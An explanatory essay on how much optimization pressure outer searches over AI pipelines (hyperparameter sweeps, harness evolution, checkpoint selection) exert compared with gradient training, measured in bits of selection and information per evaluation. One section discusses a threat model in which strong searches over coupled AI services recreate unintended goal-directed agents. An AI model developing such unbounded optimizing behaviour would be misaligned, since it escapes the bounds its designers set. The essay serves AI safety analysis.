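# How much optimization pressure a search over an AI pipeline exerts, compared with gradient training

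## Outer search and gradient training: what each one does

Gradient training and outer search shape most present-day AI systems. Gradient training sets a model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network (often billions of them), by using the derivative of a measure of error or reward to change each one slightly. Outer search, also called an outer loop, proposes versions of the system that differ in their training settings, prompts, surrounding code or even the whole model, scores each version on a set of examples, and keeps the one with the best score. It computes no derivative with respect to the weights.

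Gradient training turns random numbers into systems that hold conversations and write software, while an outer search often only chooses between a few dozen options. Optimization pressure is how far a process shifts outcomes towards a high score, compared with a stated starting point. The question is how much of it an outer search exerts, and in particular whether that is enough to build goal-directed structure, meaning machinery that selects actions by their predicted effect on some outcome and adapts when circumstances change.

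### How a gradient step changes a weight

A model with a single weight can show how gradient training works. Suppose the model multiplies its input by a weight w, and a training example has input 2 and correct output 6. With w = 1, the model outputs 2. Let the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, be half the squared error, which here is ½(2 − 6)² = 8. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is the error times the input, (2 − 6) × 2 = −8, so the loss falls as w rises. A gradient step multiplies this derivative by a small factor, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from w. With a learning rate of 0.1, w moves from 1 to 1.8, the output from 2 to 3.6, and the loss from 8 to 2.88. Further steps bring w close to 3. The derivative gives the direction of each step without testing other values of w.

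A real network applies the same rule to all its weights at once. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a lecture note for graduate students, writes the step as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − αₜgₜ

where θ is the whole list of weights, α the learning rate and g the list of derivatives, one for each weight. Backpropagation makes this affordable. The network computes its output layer by layer and stores the intermediate values; a single sweep back through the layers then yields the derivative for every weight, at a cost that grows only in proportion to the size of the computation.

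Training sets can run to billions of examples, so each step uses the derivative on one random example or a small batch of them. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and the noise limits how far a step can safely go. For a loss f whose gradient ∇f changes at a rate of at most L, Cho derives a bound on the expected loss after one step:

E[f(θₜ₊₁)] ≤ f(θₜ) − α‖∇f(θₜ)‖² + α²(L/2)E‖g‖²

The middle term is the progress, and the last is the harm from overshooting and noise. Because that harm grows with the square of the learning rate α, small steps make progress on average, but large ones can undo it. The gradient step doesn't set α, so it has to be chosen separately, often by an outer search.

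The derivative is useful only if the loss responds to small changes in the weights. The derivative of a count of wrong answers is almost always zero, because a tiny change to a weight rarely changes which answers are wrong. Supervised training, which learns from inputs paired with correct outputs, therefore uses a smooth substitute. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct output. Language models learn to predict text this way, with the next token (a word or piece of one) as the correct output.

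Reinforcement learning dispenses with correct outputs. The model produces something, and an outside procedure returns a number, the reward. Nobody can differentiate the reward procedure, but the probability that the model gave to its own output does have a derivative, and that turns out to suffice. The update follows

(R − b) ∇ log p(y | x)

where y is the output that the model happened to produce from input x, R its reward, and b a baseline, ideally the reward one would have expected. Outputs that earn more than the baseline become likelier, and outputs that earn less become rarer. Subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged while making it less noisy.

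Many tasks take a series of actions, called an episode, and often the only reward comes at the end, for example, whether a program passed its tests. The usual reinforcement learning method credits each action with the sum of the rewards that follow it, sometimes discounting distant ones. With a single final reward and no discount, every action gets the same credit. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore receives only a score, as an outer search does, but uses it to adjust every weight in the model.

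### Propose, score, keep

An outer loop has no such formula for turning a score into a change. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task in a way that fits most outer searches. Each candidate h in a space H of possible candidates has a score s(h | D), its average result on the examples in a validation set D. Ideally, the search would find the candidate with the highest score in all of H, but it is limited to N attempts, so it returns the highest-scoring candidate it has tried.

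In principle, one could also differentiate the final loss with respect to training settings such as the learning rate. But the derivative would have to run through the entire training process, which Cho notes usually takes too much computation. Practitioners therefore treat training as a black box. In random search, they draw K settings from a prior distribution, train a model with each, and keep the setting whose model does best. A more sophisticated variant fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting, favouring those with a large expected improvement over the current best.

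Candidates need to be scored on data that training has not used, because a model may have memorised its training examples. Machine learning practitioners therefore divide their data into three sets. Gradient steps use the training set to adjust the weights, the outer search compares candidates on the validation set, and the test set is held back until the search is over. The test set is needed because the winning candidate was chosen partly for how well it suits the particular validation examples, so its score on them is no longer a fair forecast of how it will do elsewhere. Researchers do not always keep the data for searching and final testing separate. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, criticise earlier work for searching with feedback from the same benchmark tasks on which it then reported its results.

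### The main kinds of outer search

The oldest kind of outer search is the hyperparameter sweep. A hyperparameter is anything the developer sets and gradient training doesn't change, such as the learning rate, the batch size (how much data goes into each gradient step) or the design of the network. For language-model training, *Predictable Scale* (2025) laid out eight learning rates and eight batch sizes, each evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, giving 64 possible combinations. Sweeps are often much smaller. *Depth Memory* (2026), a paper on network architecture, tried three learning rates for a standard design with 1.5 billion weights. The held-out losses were 2.2554 at a rate of 0.0005, 2.2496 at 0.001 and 2.2633 at 0.002, so the middle rate was best. Measuring each loss took a training run over 100 billion tokens.

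Even three runs may be too many for the largest models, so developers extrapolate from smaller ones. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes sweeps on models of about 5 and 10 billion weights, from which its developers fitted a formula for the best learning rate. The formula gave 0.00051 with one validation set and 0.00082, give or take 0.00021, with revised sets. Because an outer search finds the best setting according to its metric, changing the validation text can shift the result by more than half.

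A newer kind of search keeps the model's weights fixed and varies the harness, or scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which the model receives a task and acts on it. The simplest version tries different wordings of a prompt. More ambitious versions rewrite the whole program, using a language model as the proposer, which generates candidates. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent reads the code, scores and execution records of earlier harnesses and writes new ones. Those that pass an interface check are evaluated, and their results are added to the files for the next round. A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. Hong and colleagues allow only 15 attempts per benchmark but measure each one more carefully, running every candidate five times on a validation set of roughly 100 tasks.

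The last main kind of search chooses among finished models. Training produces checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at successive steps, and the last one is not always the best. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes testing checkpoints from two reinforcement-learning runs on a 19-item benchmark. Every checkpoint passed at least 14 items, but scores rose and fell between neighbouring checkpoints. The two that shipped, from steps 690 and 590, each had the top score of its run. Developers also choose between separate training runs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analyses the effect of a company privately entering several variants of a model on a public leaderboard and picking the highest scorer. The variants may differ in their initial weights, random seeds, training data or hyperparameters, so the spread in their scores reflects both real differences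 in skill and luck.

In this last case, the outer search and gradient training interact most directly. Gradient training produced everything useful in the candidates, and the search only chooses among them.

### A running example

As an example of scale, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, searched for harnesses on several benchmarks, including HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. The model that answers the questions, Qwen3.5-9B, has about nine billion weights, which stay fixed throughout. Each run starts from one initial program, and a second language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, makes 80 proposals. The search can use 300 questions to compare them, and another 300 are held out for the final test.

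Luo and colleagues mainly want to know how to use fewer evaluations, so many of their searches score candidates on only some of the questions. In the running example, all 80 harnesses instead answer all 300 validation questions, and each answer is either right or wrong. The evaluation budget is therefore 80 × 300 = 24,000 answers.

One candidate might pass the question straight to the model. Another might have the model write search queries, fetch documents and then answer, while a third might collect several answers and take the most common. Suppose the initial harness gets 180 questions right, a score of 0.60, and the best of the 80 gets 216, a score of 0.72. The loop keeps the best harness and discards the rest. That harness's score on the 300 test questions is a more reliable measure of its performance than the 0.72.

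If the 80 candidates had been random draws from a fixed pool, keeping the best would amount to log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits of selection. Gradient training of the same model on the same 300 questions would compute about nine billion derivatives at every step. Neither figure is enough to determine how much optimization pressure each method exerts. Nine billion derivatives computed from a few questions don't provide nine billion independent pieces of information, and the proposer already knows a good deal about writing harnesses, so its candidates aren't random draws.

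### Why the strength of the search matters

Much of the interest in this question comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which proposed comprehensive AI services as a safer way to build advanced AI. Many components, each built for a bounded task such as translation or route planning, would together do what people might otherwise want from a single general agent. Drexler expects strong optimization to help keep the components narrow, provided their objectives are bounded in space, time and scope and penalize resource use and side effects, because a component then has no resources to spare for abilities its task does not need. But suppose a company connects a few dozen such services and lets an outer search adjust the prompts, settings and connections of the whole system to increase revenue. The search will favour whatever combination brings in revenue, and the bounds on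 the separate tasks need not hold for the combination. Drexler acknowledges that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and calls for further study of the conditions that would prevent it. A weak outer search would do little more than tune the system, but a strong one could bring back the kind of optimizer that the division into services was meant to avoid.

A loop that scores 80 harnesses and keeps the best is an optimizer, even if a weak one. It doesn't follow that its product is an optimizer too. The learning-rate sweep in *Depth Memory* was also an optimizer, and it produced the number 0.001, which doesn't optimize anything. Drexler draws the same distinction within reinforcement learning, between the training system, which runs and updates agents, and the agents themselves, but warns that designers can merge the two levels.

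A harness is a harder case than a learning rate because it is a program. The search in the running example could find a harness that drafts several answers, checks each against the retrieved documents and returns the best supported one. Such a harness performs a small optimization for each question, and its checking routine would be new structure built by the search. The search could also find a prompt that gets the fixed model to plan towards some outcome. Gradient training would already have produced the ability to plan, so the search would only have elicited it, which may take far less selection than building it.

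## Measuring selection in bits

To say how much more selection one process applies than another, one needs a unit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes in order of preference, and find the share of them that are at least as good as the outcome the process reached. The optimization power, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

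OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

If a process reaches the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, the share of outcomes at least as good is 2/8 and the optimization power is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share, so a one-in-a-million outcome is about 20 bits. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable and makes independent selections add up. Hitting a one-in-eight target and an independent one-in-four target takes 3 + 2 = 5 bits. Yudkowsky had already measured selection in evolution this way in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two parents have 16 children, of whom on average only two reproduce, each generation undergoes 3 bits of selection.

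The simplest version counts every possible outcome equally. MacDermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, instead weights outcomes by how likely they would have been without the optimizer, so the share of outcomes at least this good becomes the probability of doing at least this well by default. This also works when there are infinitely many outcomes. For an outer search, the natural default is a candidate taken from the proposer without any selection.

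### The best of N candidates

Suppose a search draws N candidates independently from the starting distribution and keeps the best. On average, 1/(N + 1) of the distribution scores above the winner, so the search achieves roughly log₂ N bits of selection. That gives 6.3 bits for the 80 candidates in the running example and about 10 bits for a thousand.

Selecting for k bits requires testing about 2ᵏ candidates. Wentworth (2021) applies this to hiring in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*. If a recruit must be above the median in several unrelated skills, each skill adds one bit and doubles the number of people to test. Testing everyone on Earth yields only about 34 bits. Training a recruit instead takes effort roughly proportional to the number of skills, provided somebody knows how to teach them.

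The KL divergence is a related figure, which measures how far selection moves the whole distribution of results. To calculate it, give each candidate a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting distribution that scores below it. For a single random candidate, every value of u is equally likely, so the probability density is 1 throughout. The best of N has a rank below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability uᴺ. Its density is therefore N·uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old one, taken over the new distribution:

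KL = ln N + (N − 1)·E[ln u] = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/N for the best of N. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. For 80 candidates it is 3.39 nats, or 4.9 bits, compared with 6.3 bits for log₂ 80.

The KL divergence is smaller because taking the best of 80 candidates does not reliably reach the top 1/80 of the distribution. A process that always picked a random point from the top 1/80 would have a KL divergence of exactly log₂ 80, but in about 37% of searches, none of the 80 candidates comes from that top fraction. As N grows, the difference between log₂ N and the KL divergence approaches one nat, or 1.44 bits.

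This formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers often treated it as exact. Their example is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 is the better answer. Choosing the best of N outputs can at most double the probability of a 1, from 0.5 to 1, so the KL divergence never exceeds 1 bit. The formula gives 4.9 bits for N = 80 and grows without limit as N increases.

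The formula fails here because the same output keeps coming up. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ nats, which is tiny for long texts that a model would hardly ever write twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is also an upper bound for more general kinds of output, and that it is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score. In the running example, harnesses scored on 300 questions can tie, so 4.9 bits is an upper limit.

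Both figures assume that the candidates are independent draws from one distribution. Many searches instead work in rounds, each starting from the previous winner, so selection can accumulate. For 60 independent candidates, the KL divergence is at most 4.5 bits. For 20 rounds of three candidates, it is at most 20 × (ln 3 − 2/3) nats, or about 12.5 bits, relative to the same process with a random pick in each round. The search reaches that maximum only if the final candidate preserves the effect of every earlier choice. Evolution also accumulates selection, which is why it can produce a rabbit when shaking a box of atoms cannot, as Yudkowsky points out in *Optimization* (2008).

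### What the bits buy

How much a search gains from each bit depends on how quality varies among the candidates. The simplest assumption is a normal distribution, for which Gwern Branwen, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, compares ways to compute the average quality of the best of N. Mroueh proves a more general limit. If very good outcomes are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, any process that moves the distribution by a given KL divergence, in nats, can raise the average score by at most

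√(2σ² × KL)

The table compares the normal case with this limit. The last two columns are in standard deviations above the mean of the starting distribution.

| Candidates (N) | log₂ N | KL divergence, at most (bits) | Average best of N | Limit on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 80 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.43 | 2.61 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 18.5 | 4.86 | 5.06 |
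| 10 billion | 33.2 | 31.8 | 6.45 | 6.64 |

Going from 1,000 candidates to a million doubles the bits but increases the best candidate's distance above the mean by only about half, from 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations. Suppose the harnesses in the running example average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and there is no measurement noise. The best of 80 would then score about 0.72, the best of 1,000 about 0.76, and the best of a million about 0.84. With 300 questions per harness, searching a million harnesses would take 300 million answers, compared with 24,000 for searching 80.

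Mroueh's limit applies to reinforcement learning as well as to selection. No algorithm can exceed it unless the starting distribution has heavier tails, meaning that exceptionally good outcomes are more common. If quality followed an exponential distribution, the best of 1,000 candidates would lie 6.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a million 13.4, so doubling the bits would roughly double the gain. Quality may well be close to normally distributed in a search that only rewords a prompt, but a search that can rewrite the whole harness might occasionally find a much better design, in which case extra candidates would be more useful.

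### Easy tasks, accidents and luck

Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objects that bits measure how hard an outcome is to find, not how good it is. An AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better, and Armstrong sees nothing to fear in that. A reader replied with a task on which half of all solutions score at least 0.99 out of 1. One bit of selection is enough to get 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The reader defended the measure and attributed the small gain to the task, which leaves little room for optimization.

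That defence is sound, but it means that bits alone cannot show what a search has accomplished. Two searches that each keep the best of 80 harnesses apply the same number of bits, but one could raise the score from 0.60 to 0.72 and the other from 0.985 to 0.99.

Bits also don't measure how sophisticated a method is. Another reader of Armstrong's post compared finding the number that must be added to x to give z with finding variable values that make a logical formula true. When a random guess is equally likely to solve an example of either problem, both examples take the same number of bits to solve. But the first problem needs only a subtraction, while nobody knows an efficient general method for the second.

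The measure also ignores the resources a search uses, so an exhaustive search gets the highest possible figure if it has time to finish. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky divides by the resources used, which gives something closer to intelligence than to power. The one-weight model, whose correct weight is 3, shows how much the resources needed can vary between methods. A weight chosen at random between −100 and 100 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing within 0.1 of the correct value, so getting that close counts as about 10 bits. Random search needs about 1,000 tries to get there. With a learning rate of 0.1, each gradient step removes 40% of the remaining distance, so 14 steps are enough from any starting weight in the range.

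Rare outcomes can also occur without any optimization. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion. If somebody looks at the sequence and then declares it the best possible one, the formula gives 30 bits. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that a claim about what a process prefers help predict something. Writing down the sequence as the supposed goal takes 30 bits and doesn't help predict the next 30 flips.

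An outer search ranks candidates by a validation metric chosen in advance, so developers avoid this mistake as long as they stick to that metric. If they instead try eight metrics and report the one on which the winner looks best, they can inflate the measurement by as much as 3 bits that don't come from selecting candidates.

Even when the order is fixed in advance, a single impressive outcome may be luck. Without any selection, a random candidate averages 1.4 bits, and one in 1,024 reaches 10 bits or more. The best of 80 random candidates averages about 7.2 bits, which is more than log₂ 80 because a few very rare winners raise the average. About one such search in 13 reaches 10 bits or more.

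A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared the measure to a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Both can mislead because a result that is unlikely by chance may be even less likely under the alternative. If any real optimizer in some setting would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

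MacDermott deals with luck by averaging the bits over all the outcomes an action might lead to. For an outer search, this would mean repeating the whole search several times. Repetition helps when luck affects which candidates come up, but noisy scores can also let mediocre candidates win.

### Taking the size of the gain into account

Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of outcomes. MacDermott looks for a version that also uses a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, so that the sizes of the differences count. But a utility function has no natural scale or zero point. Scoring harnesses from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1 expresses the same preferences, so it should not change the amount of optimization. Altair explored formal versions of Yudkowsky's measure in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012). MacDermott reports that Altair ran into this problem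 of scale and zero point when trying to define optimization by the rate at which utility changes.

One of MacDermott's own attempts measures how much better each outcome's utility is than the worst outcome's. It takes the average difference expected by default and calculates what fraction of that average comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Changing the scale or zero point of the utility function doesn't change this fraction. But MacDermott rejects the measure because it depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

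The measure also fails in the sort of case that motivated it. Suppose a harness is equally likely to score 0.50, 0.71 or 0.72. Reaching 0.71 should count for more than reaching 0.51 would if that were the middle score, because 0.71 is nearly as good as the best score. But the measure gives zero bits in both cases, because it counts only utility above the worst outcome, and the top two outcomes account for all of that. Adding an impossible outcome with a score of −1,000 raises the result to about 0.58 bits, which is what Yudkowsky's ranking-based measure gives. MacDermott expected such an addition to push the result towards zero.

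MacDermott also examines a proposal by Wentworth, which turns the utility function into a probability distribution. In MacDermott's version, each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to making outcomes as unsurprising as possible under that distribution, and surprise is naturally measured in bits. But the difference in bits between two actions is simply the difference in their expected utility. An improvement from 0.60 to 0.72 would count as 0.12 bits, while the same improvement written as 60 to 72 would count as 12 bits. MacDermott concludes that a good measure has yet to be found.

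For weak optimizers, a reader of MacDermott's post suggests replacing bits with the number of standard deviations by which the result exceeds the mean of the starting distribution. This measure reflects the size of the gain and is unaffected by changes to the scale or zero point. It suits outer searches well because a few dozen unselected candidates are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation. However, it is not a substitute for bits because it doesn't measure how rare the result is. Three standard deviations above the mean corresponds to 9.5 bits under a normal distribution but only 5.8 under an exponential one. Reporting both figures, along with the scores themselves, avoids most of the problems with using any one of them.

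### Choosing the starting distribution

These alternatives all still need a starting distribution, and changing it can change the answer enormously. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky considers a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Hardly any of the possible arrangements of those atoms make a vehicle of any kind, so the car represents a vast amount of optimization relative to all arrangements, but much less relative to vehicles that already run.

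The number of bits of selection in the winning harness from the running example also depends on the baseline. A string of random characters almost never forms a working program, so even a poor harness is extremely rare relative to random text. Most of the bits measured this way come from the training that taught DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the language model that writes the candidates, to write programs, so they should not be credited to the outer search. Relative to that model's unselected proposals, the winner might be one in 80, or 6.3 bits. If a stronger model could do as well on one in four attempts, the same harness would represent only 2 bits of selection from that model's proposals.

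This makes it hard to use bits to follow progress over time. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) argues that Yudkowsky's measure only describes how to infer the presence of an optimizer from evidence, and cannot identify the pace of AI development. If each year's searches start from that year's proposers, the bits needed to reach a given score will fall as the proposers improve. Yudkowsky notes a similar effect in people, who give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find it hard.

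Some of MacDermott's readers have a deeper objection: probabilities describe what somebody knows, while optimization ought to be a fact about the world. If somebody knew exactly what an optimizer was going to do, its success wouldn't surprise them, and there might seem to be no optimization to measure. In the reply's example, a robot tidies a room that would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it, so the robot achieves 11 bits. Knowing in advance that the robot will succeed doesn't change this, because the comparison is with the same room without the robot. One could make that comparison by experiment, setting up the same mess twice and leaving the robot out once.

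That experiment is easy to run for an outer search. The proposer writes 1,000 harnesses without seeing any scores, and the experimenter counts how many do at least as well as the winner. If 12 of them do, the share is 1.2% and the winner represents 6.4 bits of selection. The result depends on which proposer wrote the harnesses and which metric ranked them, so a figure in bits is meaningful only with a stated starting distribution and order of preference. For the running example, a complete statement would be that the search achieved about 6.3 bits relative to independent proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ranked by their scores on the 300 validation questions.

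## What one evaluation teaches the optimizer

Two methods can achieve the same number of bits with very different amounts of work. In the one-weight model, 14 gradient steps achieved as much as about 1,000 random tries. Both methods ran the model at every step or try, but the gradient steps made more progress per run.

### From one bit to a gradient

Suppose the outer loop in the running example tests a new harness on the 300 validation questions. If it records only whether the harness beats the current best, it gets at most 1 bit. If it records the score, there are 301 possible totals, so it gets at most log₂ 301, or about 8.2 bits. If it records which questions the harness got right, it gets at most 300 bits.

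The loop will usually get less than this. A yes-or-no result supplies a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. If "yes" has probability p, the average information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When only one new harness in 80 beats the current best, learning whether a given harness does so provides about 0.1 bits. A score also provides less information than its range of possible values suggests, because it partly reflects luck. Suppose the harnesses' true accuracies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the choice of 300 questions adds a random error of about 0.03. A score then provides only about 1 bit about a harness's true accuracy.

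The list of individual results contains more information than their total, but a loop that keeps the top scorer uses only the total. To use the individual results, the proposer would need to know which part of the harness caused which failure. A language model can sometimes work this out from the written record of a run.

For a model's weights, the gradient solves this attribution problem by giving a direction for every weight, and computing it takes relatively little work. John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025), a study of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), counts the multiplications for a layer with an N × N weight matrix. Computing the layer's output takes N², passing the error signal back to its inputs takes another N², and computing the derivatives for all the weights takes N² more. A full gradient therefore takes about three times as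 much computation as a forward pass (a single run of the model). Measuring the derivatives one weight at a time would take an extra forward pass for every weight, or about nine billion for the model in the running example.

The gradient is computed from both the examples and the model's equations, which specify how each weight affects the output. A search that uses only scores has to estimate those effects by trial and error.

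### Searching in many dimensions

A search can estimate a gradient from scores alone. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, use a method that nudges all the weights at once in a random direction z, then nudges them the opposite way, and compares the two losses. For a small nudge ε, the estimate is

ĝ = z · [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε

The fraction is the slope of the loss along z. The method then moves the weights along z, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of the slope. The average of ĝ over all random directions is essentially equal to the true gradient.

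But in a space with d dimensions, a single random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient's squared length, and the rest of the step is perpendicular to the gradient. Malladi and colleagues show that the squared length of the resulting gradient estimate is, on average, d times that of the true gradient. In Cho's bound on the loss after one step, this leaves the progress term unchanged but multiplies the harm term by d. To compensate, the learning rate has to shrink by a factor of d, which reduces the progress per step by the same factor. Averaging over many random directions improves each step, but every extra direction requires two more forward passes.

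Noise imposes a further penalty. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, study the problem of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in n dimensions. When measurements are exact, methods without gradients can improve as fast as gradient methods, apart from a factor that depends on n. When each measurement of the function's height has random error with variance σ², no method can guarantee an average error, after T measurements, smaller than a constant times

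√(nσ²/T)

Methods that use noisy gradients reach an error proportional to 1/T. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 10 times as many gradients, compared with 100 times as many height measurements.

The difference comes from the shape of a bowl near its lowest point. At a small distance δ from that point, the height exceeds the minimum by about δ², while the slope is about δ. When measurements are noisy, it takes about 1/δ⁴ of them to detect the difference in height but only about 1/δ² to detect the slope. The remaining error is the excess height, about δ², so these counts are about 1/error² and 1/error.

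The dimension n matters because the search needs more bits of information as n grows. Jamieson and colleagues construct at least 2^(n/8) nearly identical bowls with lowest points in different places. Identifying the right bowl takes at least n/8 bits, and each noisy measurement supplies only a tiny fraction of a bit because the bowls are so similar.

They also give an algorithm that uses only comparisons of which of two points seems lower, not their heights. Its error shrinks with the number of measurements at the same √(1/T) rate, although its guarantee worsens faster as dimensions are added. So when measurements are noisy, a numerical score may provide little more information than a comparison. The error can instead fall exponentially if each comparison has a fixed chance above one half of picking the better point, however close the two are. Validation scores don't meet this condition,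 because when two harnesses are nearly equal in quality, the better one scores higher only slightly more than half the time.

These bounds describe the worst case for smooth, bowl-shaped functions, and neither a language model's loss nor a space of programs has that shape. They explain why search without gradients tends to slow down, but they can't predict by how much in a particular case.

### When few directions matter

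Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, using random nudges to the weights and 1,000 examples for each of 11 tasks. Their method, MeZO, took 20,000 steps where ordinary gradient training took 625. That is 32 times as many, far below the factor of 13 billion that the worst case would suggest. On seven of the tasks, the best version of MeZO came within one percentage point of gradient training or beat it. On others the gap was wide. For example, MeZO reached 69.6% on one language-inference task, while gradient training reached 83.9%.

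Their explanation is that sideways movement does harm only where the loss curves. If the loss curves appreciably in a few directions and is almost flat in the rest, most of a random step is harmless. They measure how concentrated the curvature is with the effective rank r, the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. The slowdown is then proportional to r instead of the number of weights.

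Measuring r for a large language model would have taken too much compute, so the case for a small r rests on earlier studies. These found that trained networks have few strongly curved directions and that fine-tuning can succeed when confined to fewer than 200 dimensions. *Enhancing Zeroth-order Fine-tuning for Language Models with Low-rank Structures* (2024) adds indirect support. Its method restricts the random nudges to a low-rank structure like that of real gradients, and it beats MeZO in 10 of 12 comparisons on models with 30 and 66 billion weights.

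MeZO's efficiency depends on earlier gradient training. Malladi and colleagues assume in their theory that the model has, in effect, already trained on the task for many steps, and in their experiments MeZO worked only with a prompt that made the task resemble the original training text. The results therefore show that search can adjust a trained model efficiently, but are no evidence that it could train one from random weights.

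MeZO can also optimize accuracy directly, as an outer loop does, because it doesn't need a derivative. On RoBERTa-large, a model with 350 million weights, this raised accuracy on a sentiment task from 79.0% to 92.7%, close to the 93.3% that MeZO reached with the smooth cross-entropy loss. On a question-classification task, MeZO reached 68.6% when optimizing accuracy and 94.3% with cross-entropy. Accuracy doesn't measure how close the wrong answers were to being right, and on some tasks losing that information makes the result much worse.

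### How bits add up over rounds

A choice among k options can record at most log₂ k bits. A search that makes such a choice in each of T rounds has kᵀ possible histories, so the choices can record at most

T log₂ k bits

That is 31.7 bits for 20 rounds of three harnesses, compared with 5.9 for 60 harnesses in a single round.

In the same way, someone with 20 yes-or-no questions can identify one object among about a million if each question splits the remaining possibilities in half. Testing the objects one by one would take half a million tries on average.

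MeZO is an unusually clear example. A random seed determines the direction of every nudge, so the training data contributes only the measured slope to each step, and the slope fits in two bytes. Malladi and colleagues can store a fine-tuned version of a model with 66 billion weights as just the original model, the seed and 20,000 two-byte numbers. Each number holds at most 16 bits, so the data contributed at most 320,000 bits, even though all 66 billion weights changed.

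The same limit applies to a harness search if the proposer learns only which candidate won each round. If it also reads scores, failed questions or execution records, it receives more information, so the limit is higher.

### Bits per episode

Thinking Machines argues that reinforcement learning provides much less information than supervised training because it learns from a reward alone. In supervised training, each token of a correct text supplies some information, so the total grows with the length of the text. Policy gradient, the usual form of reinforcement learning, gets about 1 bit from an entire episode if the reward is simply right or wrong.

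The argument follows from the update, (R − b) ∇ log p(y | x). Computing the second factor requires no knowledge of how the reward works, so only R − b carries information about what earns a reward. Multiplying it by nine billion derivatives adds no such information. If R − b can take B distinguishable values, the update conveys at most log₂ B bits of this information, whatever the size of the model.

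Thinking Machines tested a consequence of this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on instead. The smallest standard add-on for an eight-billion-weight Llama model has about three million weights. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it did as well as training the whole model. In supervised training, small add-ons fell behind once the data exceeded what they could hold. These results fit the theory but test it only loosely, because the reinforcement learning run supplied far less information than three million weights can hold. It used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives 320,000 bits at 1 bit per attempt.

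The 1-bit figure is also a maximum, which applies only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model answers correctly with probability p, showing it the correct answer supplies −log₂ p bits, while telling it whether its attempt was right supplies H(p) bits on average. At p = 1/100,000, roughly the chance of guessing a token at random, these are 16.6 bits and 0.0002 bits. At p = 0.5, both are 1 bit. Reinforcement learning therefore gets almost no information from tasks the model nearly always fails, and none if it never succeeds.

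In a small experiment, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* trained a simple network to memorise one number out of N. When shown the number, the network learned it in two episodes for every N tested. When told only whether its guess was right or wrong, it took 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. A guess with a 1% chance of success supplies only about 0.08 bits, so gaining the 6.6 bits needed to identify one number out of 100 would take roughly 80 guesses. That is much closer to the result than the write-up's comparison of 6.6 bits with 1 bit, which can't explain a gap of 65 to 1. An attempt to repeat the experiment with language models failed for practical reasons, and only 3 of 120 runs learned the number.

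More informative feedback isn't always better. The same experiment also tested a reward that grew as the guess got closer. With this reward, the network needed 7,004 episodes to succeed at N = 10 and had not succeeded after 10,000 at N = 100. It kept making guesses that earned only partial reward.

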